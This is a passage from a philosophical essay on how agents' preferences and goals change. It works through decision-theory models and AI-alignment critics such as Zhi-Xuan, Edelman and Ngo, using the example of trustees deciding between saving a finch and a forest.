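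News can still cause such a change. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), imagine an outgoing person who loses all interest in company after learning by letter that a loved one has died. The letter causes the new preference but doesn't justify it, because it doesn't show that parties were worse than the person had thought. The trustees must also have learned a lot during their years on the island, and the dispute is about whether any of it was a reason to rank the forest above the finch.

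### Preferences that depend on what moves the agent

People usually rank things by a few of their properties and ignore the rest. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) call the properties that count for an agent at a given moment motivationally salient. The set of these properties is the agent's motivational state, M. The agent also has a weighing relation, a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. The agent prefers option x to option y in state M if the combination of properties in M that x has ranks above the combination of properties in M that y has.

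Suppose the trustees must choose between keeping the finch alive in an aviary while loggers cut down the forest, and saving the forest but losing the finch. Their weighing relation ranks saving both first, then the forest alone, then the finch alone, then neither.

| What moves the trustees | What counts for the aviary plan | What counts for the forest plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finch | finch | nothing | aviary |
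| Finch and forest | finch | forest | forest |
| Only the forest | nothing | forest | forest |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | indifferent |

In the early years only the finch motivates them, and they choose the aviary. Once the forest becomes salient too, they reverse their choice. They knew from the start that the aviary plan would mean losing the forest, and their ranking of the combinations never changed.

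Dietrich and List prove that preferences have this structure exactly when they meet two conditions, provided that the overlap of any two possible motivational states is also possible. First, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, the agent's preference between two options does not change when a property that neither option has becomes salient.

An earlier paper puts numbers on the idea. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give each option a position on several dimensions and add up the values of the salient ones:

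u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S,

where S is the set of salient dimensions and v_j(x_j) is the value of x's position on dimension j. They derive this form for agents with at least three dimensions that can move them. The trustees might have survival, wildness and the state of the forest. Let survival be worth 0.5 and wildness another 0.5, and leave the forest out for now. If only survival is salient, breeding scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and restoration scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When wildness becomes salient as well, wild survival is worth 1, so restoration rises to 0.6 while breeding stays at 0.45.

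The trust switches plans, as it did after the aviary visit, but here no probability has changed. These trustees have one utility function at a time, whereas the trustees who were unsure about wildness averaged two.

The model has so much freedom that it might seem able to fit any behaviour, but Dietrich and List reply that it makes predictions once someone adds a hypothesis about which contexts make which properties salient. Even a limit on the number of salient properties has consequences, since an agent with at most three can sort its options into no more than eight ranks. This reply is fair for behaviour that an experimenter can observe in many contexts. But the trustees changed their minds about the forest only once, and without independent evidence of salience, saying that the forest became salient to them adds little to saying that they began to care about it.

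### Whether the change could be learning after all

A defender of the fact-learning view could divide the options more finely and treat every shift in salience as information about which fine-grained outcome an option will bring. Dietrich and List object that this requires the agent to have beliefs and preferences about a vast number of extra possibilities, including some it had never thought of.

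Their example of a man fighting an alcohol addiction is harder to redescribe as learning. He stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the attractions of wine would become salient and he would come to prefer drinking. If he would only be learning how much he had wanted wine all along, he would have a reason to go in, because free information about one's own utility function can't have negative expected value for an agent who will use it well. He stays out because he doesn't regard the change in his preference as learning.

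Predictable swings in what someone cares about are also evidence that some changes of goal are not updates. Suppose a trustee knows that every trip to the island leaves her caring mostly about wildness and every budget meeting leaves her caring mostly about numbers. If a Bayesian foresaw that the next trip would raise her probability that wildness matters, she would already have raised it. So the trustee can't foresee both swings and treat both as learning. She is ranking the same future for the same birds in both places, so we can't explain the swings by saying that she wants one thing on the island and another in the office.

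Other examples are less convincing. Dietrich and List describe consumers who switched from SUVs to small cars once climate change became a political issue, although everyone already knew that SUVs burn a lot of petrol. But energy costs were rising too, and Dietrich and List only presume that the shift would remain after correcting for price. They also mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. He may well have learned something from the crash, such as how little his money comforted him.

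Even the good examples don't rule out a fixed utility function. Dietrich and List point out that one can treat the weighing relation as a stable preference over options as the agent perceives them, so that only the perception changes. Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that the model doesn't capture a change in fundamental preferences, meaning preferences that don't rest on any others. Keeping the weighing relation fixed also limits what the model can explain. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student for whom a lot of mathematics always counts against a course. Whatever becomes salient, this student can never come to prefer a mathematical course to a well-taught one without mathematics. If the student does grow to love mathematics, the weighing relation must have changed, and Dietrich and List don't explain how that happens.

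### Carrying a new desire through the others

Richard Bradley distinguishes three models of preference change. In classical conditioning, the agent gains information but keeps its basic beliefs and desires. In Jeffrey conditioning, its prior beliefs can also change. In Bradley's own model, generalised conditioning, its basic desires can change too. This fits the idea in *The kinematics of belief and desire* that a preference can be a judgement.

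The agent begins with a new attitude to some set of mutually exclusive possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, which together cover every case. Let V be the old desirabilities, W the new ones and Q the new probabilities. As Strohmaier and Messerli set out the rule, the new desirability of any proposition B is

W(B) = Σ [V(B | A_i) + W(A_i)] · Q(A_i | B).

Here V(B | A_i) is the extra value that B would add if A_i were true. The rule holds this extra value fixed while the value of A_i changes.

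For the trustees, the two possibilities are that the forest stands and that it falls. If it stands, the finch has a 0.6 chance of surviving in the wild, which is worth 1, so "the forest stands" is worth 0.6. The finch's survival would add 0.4 to that value, and its extinction would subtract 0.6. Suppose the trustees come to care about the forest for its own sake and raise the value of "the forest stands" to 2.6. With the same adjustments for the finch, the forest is then worth 3 with the finch and 2 without it. A plan that saves the forest but loses the finch was worth 0 before the change. It is now worth 2, more than keeping tame finches without a forest, which is still worth 0.5.

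The finch still adds 1 to the value of a standing forest. This is correct for trustees who came to love forests and still love finches. If they had also lost interest in the finch, the rule would give the wrong answer unless they represented that change separately, by dividing the possibilities more finely.

Sven Ove Hansson instead adapts the logic of belief revision. In his model, an agent adopts a new preference and then reverses as few of its others as it can, beginning with those it has marked as open to revision. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares this model with Bradley's and criticises Bradley's as unrealistic and as neglecting an important way in which preferences change. Both models describe how an agent can stay consistent once it has come to care about the forest, but neither explains why it came to care.

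Strohmaier and Messerli try to fill this gap with commitment, which they distinguish from strength of preference. In their example, Doyle and Paris prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, and both see a patient die. Doyle switches to physics and Paris doesn't, because she was more committed to her preference. A Bayesian would look for a difference in what the two expected beforehand. Strohmaier and Messerli stipulate that the death taught neither Doyle nor Paris anything relevant, so the story illustrates their theory but isn't evidence for it.

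### Making a vague end specific

Philosophers have long asked whether people can reason about their ends or only about how to achieve them. Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that they can reason about ends, and David Wiggins developed the point in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*. For someone who wants an interesting holiday, the hard part is usually deciding what would count as one, given what is possible, rather than working out how to get it. Wiggins describes this kind of deliberation as a search for the best specification of an end.

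Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) makes the idea more exact. A new end specifies an old one if anything that satisfies the new end would also satisfy the old one, and the new end adds detail, such as where, when, how or for whom. "Preserve both lineages in the wild" specifies "preserve the island finch", but "save the forest" doesn't, because the forest could survive without the finch. Richardson thinks a specification is reasonable when it makes a person's ends fit together and support one another. If the trust also wants island children to grow up hearing finches, and the children all live in the hills, it has a reason to read its purpose as including the hill birds.

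On this account, the trustees could not have learned from any observation which reading of "preserve the island finch" was right, because the phrase had no precise meaning until they arrived at one by reasoning.

Bradley models unsettled ends within decision theory by representing the agent as a group of "avatars", each with its own complete set of probabilities and desirabilities. The agent prefers one option to another only if every avatar does. Suppose one of the trustees' avatars values the survival of the shore birds alone at 0.8 and another values it at 0.5. Since restoration would save only the shore birds, the first avatar favours it and the second favours breeding, so the trustees have no preference between the plans. When the trustees settle on one reading of their goal, the group loses the avatar that held the other reading.

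This is a better model of the trustees than a probability distribution over candidate utility functions, because it doesn't require them to say how likely each reading is to be correct or to put the readings on a common scale. But it gives them no reason to dismiss one avatar and keep the other. Richardson's standard does, though a defender of expected utility could ask why fitting together should count for so much, and whether it is just one more thing that the trustees want.

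### Finding out by acting

In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), the organisation theorist James March points out that a choice involves two guesses, one about what an action will lead to and one about how the chooser will feel about the result. Theorists of choice had worked mostly on the first. March observes that goals are often vague and inconsistent, and that people partly form them through the actions meant to serve them. He doesn't regard this as simply a defect, because a sensible person may act partly to develop preferences that they don't yet have.

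Cyert and DeGroot's diner also acts to learn, ordering an unfamiliar dish to find out whether it tastes good, and Kreps's diner keeps options open for a taste that isn't yet apparent. Decision theory can handle March's cases if they are all like these. But ordering the dish doesn't cause Cyert and DeGroot's diner to like it. Suppose the trustees feed tame finches every morning for ten years and grow fond of them. Their fondness is poor evidence that tame finches had always been worth as much to them as wild ones, because the routine would probably have made them fond of the birds either way.

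An expected utility maximiser can allow for this by making the probability of each future utility function depend on the action. It then has to decide whether a fondness that an action would create counts in that action's favour. If it does, the trustees have a reason to pick whichever plan would make them easiest to please.

### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change people's core preferences and that people can't accurately imagine beforehand. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. As Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct her argument, someone deciding whether to have a child needs a utility for being a parent. Paul takes this utility to be the value of living through the outcome, which people ordinarily estimate by imagining it. People who have never had a child can't imagine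 parenthood accurately, and she thinks statistics about other parents are too coarse to show what it would be like for a particular person. They therefore can't work out the expected utility of having a child, or choose rationally in the usual sense.

The natural reply treats the unknown utility as another uncertain fact. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls this the fine-graining response. Suppose that 40% of parents who were once much like the chooser find parenthood worth 2 and 60% find it worth 4. The chooser can divide "I become a parent" into two outcomes, one where parenthood turns out to be worth 2 to them and one where it turns out to be worth 4. They can know the utility of each outcome without imagining parenthood. The expected utility of becoming a parent is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

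This applies the fact-learning view to one's future self, and it has the same difficulty with scales. Isaacs objects that the figures are meaningful only if one parent's 2 can be compared with another's 4. Paul objects that such a choice is not authentic, because the chooser relies on other people's reports instead of imagining the life.

Reuter and Messerli argue that the missing utility often doesn't matter. In an example of their method, the wishes of the chooser's partner have a weight of 0.40, money 0.35 and the experience of parenthood 0.25. The partner wants a child, and money favours neither option. Leaving out the experience, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425. This result depends on capping the experience at a quarter of the total.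 Paul thinks its value might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else, in which case the chooser isn't justified in capping it.

Some evidence also suggests that these experiences are not a special case. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Mathony and Messerli found people mispredict how happy they will be after transformative experiences as often as after other experiences. This counts against Paul if predicting one's happiness is a fair test of the imagining she has in mind. She could answer that someone might guess how happy they will be without knowing what their life will be like.

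Paul believes people can still choose rationally by asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli find this hard to reconcile with her view that choosing authentically requires imagining the outcomes, because a person can want to discover what parenthood is like without being able to imagine it.

All these replies address ignorance, but a prospective parent who knew exactly what they would come to value would still have to decide whether to act on those values now.

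### Choosing on behalf of several selves

Many of Pettigrew's cases concern people who can foresee the change in their values. Aneri, for example, is choosing between joining the police and taking a job in conservation. She values self-direction nearly as much as conformity, so police work would frustrate her given her present values. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work, and that as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. Her future values would then suit police work slightly better than her present values suit conservation.

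Isaacs would tell Aneri to maximise expected utility by her present lights. Edna Ullmann-Margalit would have her ask which set of preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew replies that this second kind of preference can change as well, so the problem returns one level up. His own proposal is that a person should decide as a group would. Pettigrew regards himself as a collective made up of past, present and future selves with different values. Each self i has a utility function u_i and a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. The expected utility of an action is

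EU(a) = Σ P(s) · Σ w_i · u_i(a(s)),

where the first sum runs over states, the second over selves, and P is the agent's present probability function.

Suppose the trustees foresee that they will come to prefer the forest plan. They now value the aviary plan at 1 and the forest plan at 0, and in ten years they will value the aviary plan at 0.2 and the forest plan at 1. If their present selves get a weight of 0.6 and their future selves 0.4, the aviary plan scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the forest plan scores 0.4. The forest plan scores higher once the future selves have more than five-ninths of the weight.

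The formula looks like an average over candidate utility functions, but the weights aren't probabilities. The trustees may be certain how their values will change, so they can't use evidence about the future to decide whether the weight should be above or below five-ninths. They also need a common scale for the two sets of values. Pettigrew thinks finding one is easier than comparing different people's values, because people have more insight into their own past selves than into other people. That is plausible for someone looking back over a few years, but Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people often misremember how much they valued an experience.

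Rationality alone puts hardly any limits on the weights, but Pettigrew suggests some reasonable ones. A self should count for more if it shares more memories, beliefs and values with the present one, which protects people from feeling alienated from their own choices. Past selves deserve some weight if the present self is benefiting from their sacrifices. If weight depends on shared values, the finch-loving trustees would give little weight to the forest-loving ones, so a larger change of goal has less effect on decisions made before it happens.

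Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests these suggestions on a pension scheme. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says he should sign, because his present values are closer to him. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later, morally better values more weight. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this adjustment, but also many others, so it gives people like Fernanda little guidance. The rule is best understood as a way of stating the choice a changing agent faces, with the agent left to supply the weights.

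### Acting for a value one doesn't yet grasp

Paul and Pettigrew both describe a person choosing between lives. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people mostly come to new values through long effort, with no single moment of decision. Her central example is a student who takes a music class in order to learn to appreciate music. The student finds much of the class dull. She would leave if she judged it by what she now enjoys, and she can't yet judge it by the love of music she hopes to have.

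Callard says that such a student acts on a proleptic reason, a reason that the student recognises as inadequate. Part of it is something she can already appreciate, such as her teacher's approval or a treat she has promised herself for listening to a whole symphony. The other part is the value of music, which she does not yet fully appreciate. She would think she had failed if she ended up with just the approval and the treats. Callard calls this process aspiration, and considers it rational even though the student can't fully say what she is after until she has it.

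Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and considers joking a waste of time. He would like to value frivolity a little more, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. Giang could let Gail's company change him, whereas Callard's student has to work at the change herself, by listening and by noticing where her listening falls short.

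Decision theorists have a good reply. The student can assign some probability to music being worth much more than she can yet tell, perhaps because people she trusts say so. Suppose the boredom of the class has a utility of −1 for her, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the class will give her an appreciation of music with a utility of 10. The expected utility of the class is then 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. She doesn't need to understand that appreciation in advance, just as someone buying a sealed box doesn't need to know what is in it. The reply also explains why she stays after a dull first month, since she would expect the first month to be dull whether or not music is worth the trouble.

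An observer could predict the music student's attendance from a probability function and a utility function, but it is less clear that these functions describe how she learns. The fact-learning view assumes a fixed rule for what counts as evidence of value, and the student's rule changes. She first takes her boredom as evidence about the symphony and later comes to take it as evidence about her own ear. A new trustee who goes out at dawn to learn why others value finches may go through the same change. To represent this change as ordinary learning, one would have to suppose that both people had the later standard from the beginning and were only uncertain whether to apply it.

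### Whether people may change in this way

The evidence that people change their fundamental preferences is reasonably strong. The man who avoids the bar behaves as though he expects to change rather than to learn. Strohmaier and Messerli add that if preferences are states of the brain, then heroin, which disrupts the brain's normal working, could be expected to alter some of them directly, and so could growing up or pregnancy. Stigler and Becker can explain the same behaviour with unchanging tastes. Bradley answers that the changes in belief they would have to assume may be as arbitrary as a change in taste, and no better supported.

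A change of goal that is not an update on evidence may still be irrational. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone whose preference for their life partner changes with the weather. On the thin conception of rationality common in economics, which Dietrich and List trace to Hume, nothing is wrong with this person as long as their preferences are consistent at any given time. An agent whose preferences change may be open to exploitation, but that is a separate criticism. Most people would say the weather is the wrong kind of reason to leave someone. Dietrich and List's model can express this criticism by comparing the properties that motivate an agent in each context with those that ought to, but it doesn't determine which properties ought to motivate the agent.

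One group of trustees might come to favour the forest after years of walking in it, and another because the sun was out on the day of the vote. Both groups could have the same weighing relation and the same salient properties, and Bradley's rule would carry either change through the rest of their preferences equally well. Kolnai, Wiggins, Richardson and Callard try to explain what the first group did right. Their answers use ideas such as one end fitting another, or a person coming to see a value more clearly, which have no counterpart in a probability or utility function.

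## The view that a utility number leaves out what a goal means

Suppose two of the trustees give tame survival a utility of only 0.5, one because finches bred in an aviary never learn the wild song, and the other because she thinks it wrong to keep birds in cages. They share the same probabilities and utilities, so they agree that restoration is better than breeding. Then a keeper finds a way to teach aviary birds the song. The first trustee now thinks tame survival is nearly as good as wild survival, say 0.9, which raises the expected utility of breeding to 0.81 and makes it the better plan. The second trustee still gives tame survival 0.5 and wants to restore the habitat. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from their original utility functions, because they were identical.

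Several critics think expected utility theory fails for agents whose goals develop, because a utility function records what an agent prefers but not why. The agent needs those reasons to work out what an old goal requires in a case it never considered.

### Thick concepts

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the problem to how little a preference contains. A preference orders two options. Whether we read it as a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgement, it contains only the idea that one option is better than the other. Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it only evaluates. Thick concepts, such as honesty, health and beauty, also describe. Calling a meal healthy, for example, recommends it and tells people something about what is in it.

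Wildness is a thick concept for the trustees. When they call a finch wild, they mean that it finds its own food and keeps away from people, and that this is a good way for a finch to live. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from concepts like this. On their account, the trustees arrived at a ranking by considering how free, healthy and secure the birds would be, not by starting with a utility of 0.5 for tame survival. An observer who records only the ranking will struggle to extend it to new options in a way the trustees would endorse.

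An obvious remedy is to compute each outcome's utility from evaluative features, as a weighted sum of its scores for song, freedom and so on. This accounts for the keeper's discovery, because one trustee's function gives weight to song and the other's to freedom. With two lineages, the trustees also have to decide how much the song matters. Let w be the share of the value of wild survival that comes from hearing finches sing on the island, with the rest coming from the existence of free finches. While everyone believed there was only one lineage, the song would last as long as the bird did, so wild survival was worth 1 whatever w was. Now suppose that only the hill birds sing. Restoration would save only the shore birds, so its expected utility is 0.6 × (1 − w), which is higher than breeding's 0.45 only if w is below a quarter. The trustees' old ranking of wild survival, tame survival and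 extinction is compatible with any value of w, but their reasons for caring about the finch might narrow it down.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but don't think it is enough. A weighted sum assumes that people can always trade one value against another at some rate. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to say which is better, or that they are equally good. (Whether a rational agent may have such gaps in its preferences is a separate dispute.) And when people do settle on a rate, the weights don't show what justified it.

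They also doubt that evaluative concepts reduce to observable features. To judge whether a research paper is novel, a reader has to compare it with what the field already knows. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do. Wildness is similar. One finch might find its own food inside a fenced valley, while another flies free but lives on seed from kitchen windowsills. A checklist that required no fence and no feeding would count neither bird as wild, but a trustee who thought about why wildness mattered might disagree about one or both. This is a good objection to a crude list of features, but it is weaker against utility functions in general, because a utility function can take the result of any calculation as its input, however complicated.

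### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options using a separate procedure for each evaluative concept, and each procedure produces its own scores or ranking. The person then commensurates these results, which means combining them into an overall ranking as far as possible. Finally, the person chooses an action based on that ranking.

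Suppose the trustees evaluate their plans for survival and for wildness. Breeding has a 0.9 chance of keeping some finches alive and no chance of keeping them wild. Restoration has a 0.6 chance of doing both. These evaluations lead to different choices depending on how the trustees combine them:

| How the trustees combine survival and wildness | Preferred plan |
|---|---|
| Give each half the weight | Restoration, by 0.6 to 0.45 |
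| Put survival first and use wildness to break ties | Breeding |
| Choose the wilder plan, but only among those with less than a 20% chance of extinction | Breeding |
| Refuse to trade one against the other | Neither |

The equal weighting reproduces the utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 that the trustees started with. Someone who saw only those utilities would not know that the 0.5 came from two separate judgements, or that the trustees had considered other ways of combining them.

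The model helps distinguish different kinds of goal change. If the trustees start caring about the forest, they add an evaluation procedure. If they decide that wildness deserves more weight, they change how they commensurate. The geneticists' discovery affects the procedure for survival, which now has to return a result when one lineage lives and the other dies. The trustees can use the model to locate this problem, but it doesn't include a method for revising the procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the model as a description of how people decide, and acknowledge that people often act from habit without going through the stages.

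The view can also be compatible with expected utility theory. If the trustees always end up with a complete ranking of lotteries that obeys the axioms, they maximise expected utility, and the three stages explain where their utilities came from. Expected utility theory does not explain this. It constrains how an agent's preferences fit together and how the agent should pursue them, but not what the agent should care about.

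### Why a ranking can't tell progress from drift

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to how companies, markets and governments track what people want. They point out that a preference can reflect a value, but also an impulse, an addiction, a fad or pressure from other people. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to family expectations. A trustee's vote for breeding likewise looks the same whether she believes in it or fears offending the donor who paid for the aviary.

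Economists and philosophers have tried to filter out the preferences that don't count, for instance by ignoring choices people make under addiction or by correcting for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such filter relies on a judgement from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information a person needs for their choice to count.

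A ranking also omits the connections between the things people value. One person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, and another may look after their health to be there for their children. When people disagree about free speech, they can argue about whether it helps a society find the truth or whether some speech threatens others' dignity. A record of preferences would show only that one group ranks free speech above moderation and the other below. Edelman and colleagues argue that this omission makes moral progress look like a change of taste. A society that turns against slavery and one that follows a new fashion have both replaced one ranking with another. A ranking also can't show whether the trustees came to prefer the forest through years of walking or because of one sunny day.

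### Why writing the values down isn't enough

One way to try to preserve the reasons is to put them into words, as many companies do in mission statements and AI developers do in principles for their models. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and think it has the opposite fault. Text can express any reason, but a plain sentence doesn't determine how to apply it or how it relates to other sentences.

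Their example is an AI system instructed to be helpful to users. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might provide them because that would help the student pass, refuse because that would help the student learn, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. All three are defensible readings of "helpful". If the developers add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, they can't predict how the new phrase will interact with the old one. Text can also contain things that aren't values, such as political slogans. One public exercise in writing principles for an AI system produced the statement that the AI should be fun.

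The trust has this problem too, because its purpose is a sentence. "Preserve the island finch" leaves open whether captivity counts as preservation and what to do if there are two finches. The trustees could ask what the founder would have wanted. Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems that ask their users similar follow-up questions only postpone the difficulty, because a system still needs some idea of what a value is to recognise a good answer. They make an exception for law, which has precedents and established procedures for interpreting its texts. If they are right, text is a poor record of a goal mainly when people haven't agreed how to interpret it.

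### What makes one value an improvement on another

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both approaches with what they call thick models of value. These are structured representations that limit what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without specifying what people should say. A model might exclude mere means to an end, such as acquiring wealth, or require that a value have grown out of real moral situations. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one, and this requirement matters most when a goal changes.

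One value can improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it, or can reconcile two values that conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respecting the person they are talking to, which explains when to be frank and when to hold back.

The trustees could reconcile numbers and wildness by deciding that they want finches that can look after themselves. Numbers would then matter because a tiny flock could die out in one bad winter, and wildness would matter because tame birds can't survive alone. This standard also lets the trustees reject the sunny weather on the day of the vote as a reason to change the goal, since good weather neither corrects a mistake in the old goal nor reconciles it with anything.

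Edelman and colleagues' theory doesn't settle what to do about the two lineages. The founder's purpose omitted that there were two. "Preserve every kind of finch on the island" repairs the omission, but so does "preserve the kind of finch the founder knew", and only the first gives the trustees a reason to save both. Somebody has to judge what counts as an error or an omission, and Edelman and colleagues leave that to the person or community who holds the value. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory rely on evaluative judgements from outside the formal structure, just as the filters they criticise do. They can fairly answer that they say so openly, and that anyone modelling value should take a position on what values are.

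### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method for collecting values along these lines. (*Full-Stack Alignment*, which uses the study as its main example, shares all three authors.) They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a chatbot might receive: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

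GPT-4, a language model, then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", which lists things a person attends to when choosing and considers part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with a dear friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second goes on the card, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake. Values that share a name can go on separate cards. One card for honesty might be about admitting the limits of one's evidence, and another about how a listener could misunderstand. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

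The participants next compared values. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other or balance it with further concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values. The result, which they call a moral graph, has 85 values and 100 links. They left a conflict unresolved only about 4% of the time.

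In the survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs was in a fair position.

The links formed only one small cycle, in which following the judgements of wisdom leads back to the starting point. This suggests that people can compare values with some consistency if they know the reasons for moving from one to the other. But GPT-4 was instructed to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would show other people equally persuasive stories in which the same values change in the opposite direction. With only 100 links among 85 values, there was also little room for cycles.

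The study has some evidence that the values apply beyond the cases that produced them. When participants chose which values would be wise for their own question, they selected 38.2% of those that came from the same question and 38.3% of those that came from a different one. But the software had already picked out values that resembled the participant's own, so those from other questions were likely to fit.

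To find the wisest values overall, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for being judged wiser than another value if that other value ranks highly itself. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people's judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This method assigns each value a number, but it also keeps the cards and links available for when the number no longer helps, as the critics want. The study didn't follow anyone whose own goal changed, and it can't show whether the trustees would reinterpret their goal better with a values card than without one.

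### Goals as models of how the world should be

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, proposes a different replacement for the utility function. He suggests that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep.

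A utility function is global because it scores every possible state of the world. To do that, it usually has to rely on simple features found in almost any world, such as how much people consume or how well off they are. Ngo contrasts this with the goal of building a great cathedral. An architect has a detailed idea of the finished building and how its parts fit together, and can't judge a cathedral by adding up scores for simple features. But the architect may be unable to say how much worse some other cathedral would be, or what chance of building one cathedral would be as good as a given chance of building another.

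Von Neumann and Morgenstern find an agent's utilities by asking questions about chances, so an architect who can't answer them doesn't have a utility function in their sense. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions. He says great artists and architects are great partly because they refuse to compromise, and they keep moving in whatever direction brings them closer to their ideal. He compares them to a rocket locked onto a target. The rocket checks whether it is on course and corrects itself if it isn't, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

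This works best for an agent that is already close to its goal. Ngo gives the example of a student who wants to run a major company. The student is too far from the goal to steer towards it and has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed. The finch trustees are in the same position when they choose between breeding and restoration. A detailed picture of a thriving island would help them manage the habitat once they had chosen restoration, but they couldn't tell from it whether a 0.6 chance of that island is worth more than a 0.9 chance of an aviary.

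Ngo suggests that the criteria for such choices come from people's identities. People adjust their lives to remain "a good person" or "successful", which is again more like steering than scoring. The trustees might restore the habitat because they think conservationists do that. When a commenter asked what makes one identity preferable to another, the answer was that people choose identities that fit their earlier ones, and that these go back to whatever their brains once rewarded. That may explain how the trustees became conservationists, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay conservationists.

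Another commenter described a simple program that acts without a utility function. It learns to predict what happens in recorded Atari games. When told that the player eventually wins, it makes the moves it predicts for such a game. It plays reasonably well and needs little computing power, but it confuses causes with coincidences and doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win. So an agent can act on a description of success alone, but it may act worse than one that compares its options.

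Ngo calls the proposal "inchoate" and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is, so the definition of a goal-model is also incomplete.

### Sense and reference

A reply to *On Goal-Models* explains the idea with the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus. They differ in sense, which is the way a name picks out its reference, because one picks out Venus as the bright star seen in the morning and the other as the bright star seen in the evening. Someone could understand both names without realising that they refer to the same thing.

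The commenter compares a utility function to reference and a goal-model to sense. A utility function is also like a lookup table that lists a program's output for every possible input, and a goal-model is like the program's source code. Two programs with different source code can produce the same table.

For the trustees, the table is their list of three utilities. One program that produces it might check what has happened to the birds the founder used to watch. Another might check whether the island still has a finch that lives nowhere else. As long as there is only one finch, the two programs give the same results. But suppose there are two lineages, the founder watched the shore birds, and only the hill lineage survives in the wild. The first program counts this as a failure and the second as a success, and the table has no entry for this outcome. De Blanc's procedure for translating goals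 uses only the table, so it can't take account of the difference between the programs.

The commenter thinks that an agent needs something like a goal-model to handle changes of world-model in general, though perhaps not in toy examples. A person who learns that something supporting their values doesn't exist can repair those values by using their understanding of how they relate to one another. This is plausible, but a program can fail too. If the trustees' program begins by looking up "the species", it will stop with an error when there are two, and it can recover only if it also contains the reason for the lookup. The comparison shows that the trustees should keep the program as well as the table, but it is a weaker objection to utility functions than it first appears, because a program that scores outcomes is a way of computing one.

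### How an agent sees its options

Decision theorists had already come across cases in which someone values the same event differently under two descriptions. In a 2009 review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Lara Buchak discusses an example from Frederic Schick. A surgeon is operating on a patient who is also a vicious murderer. The surgeon assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", despite knowing that both describe the same event.

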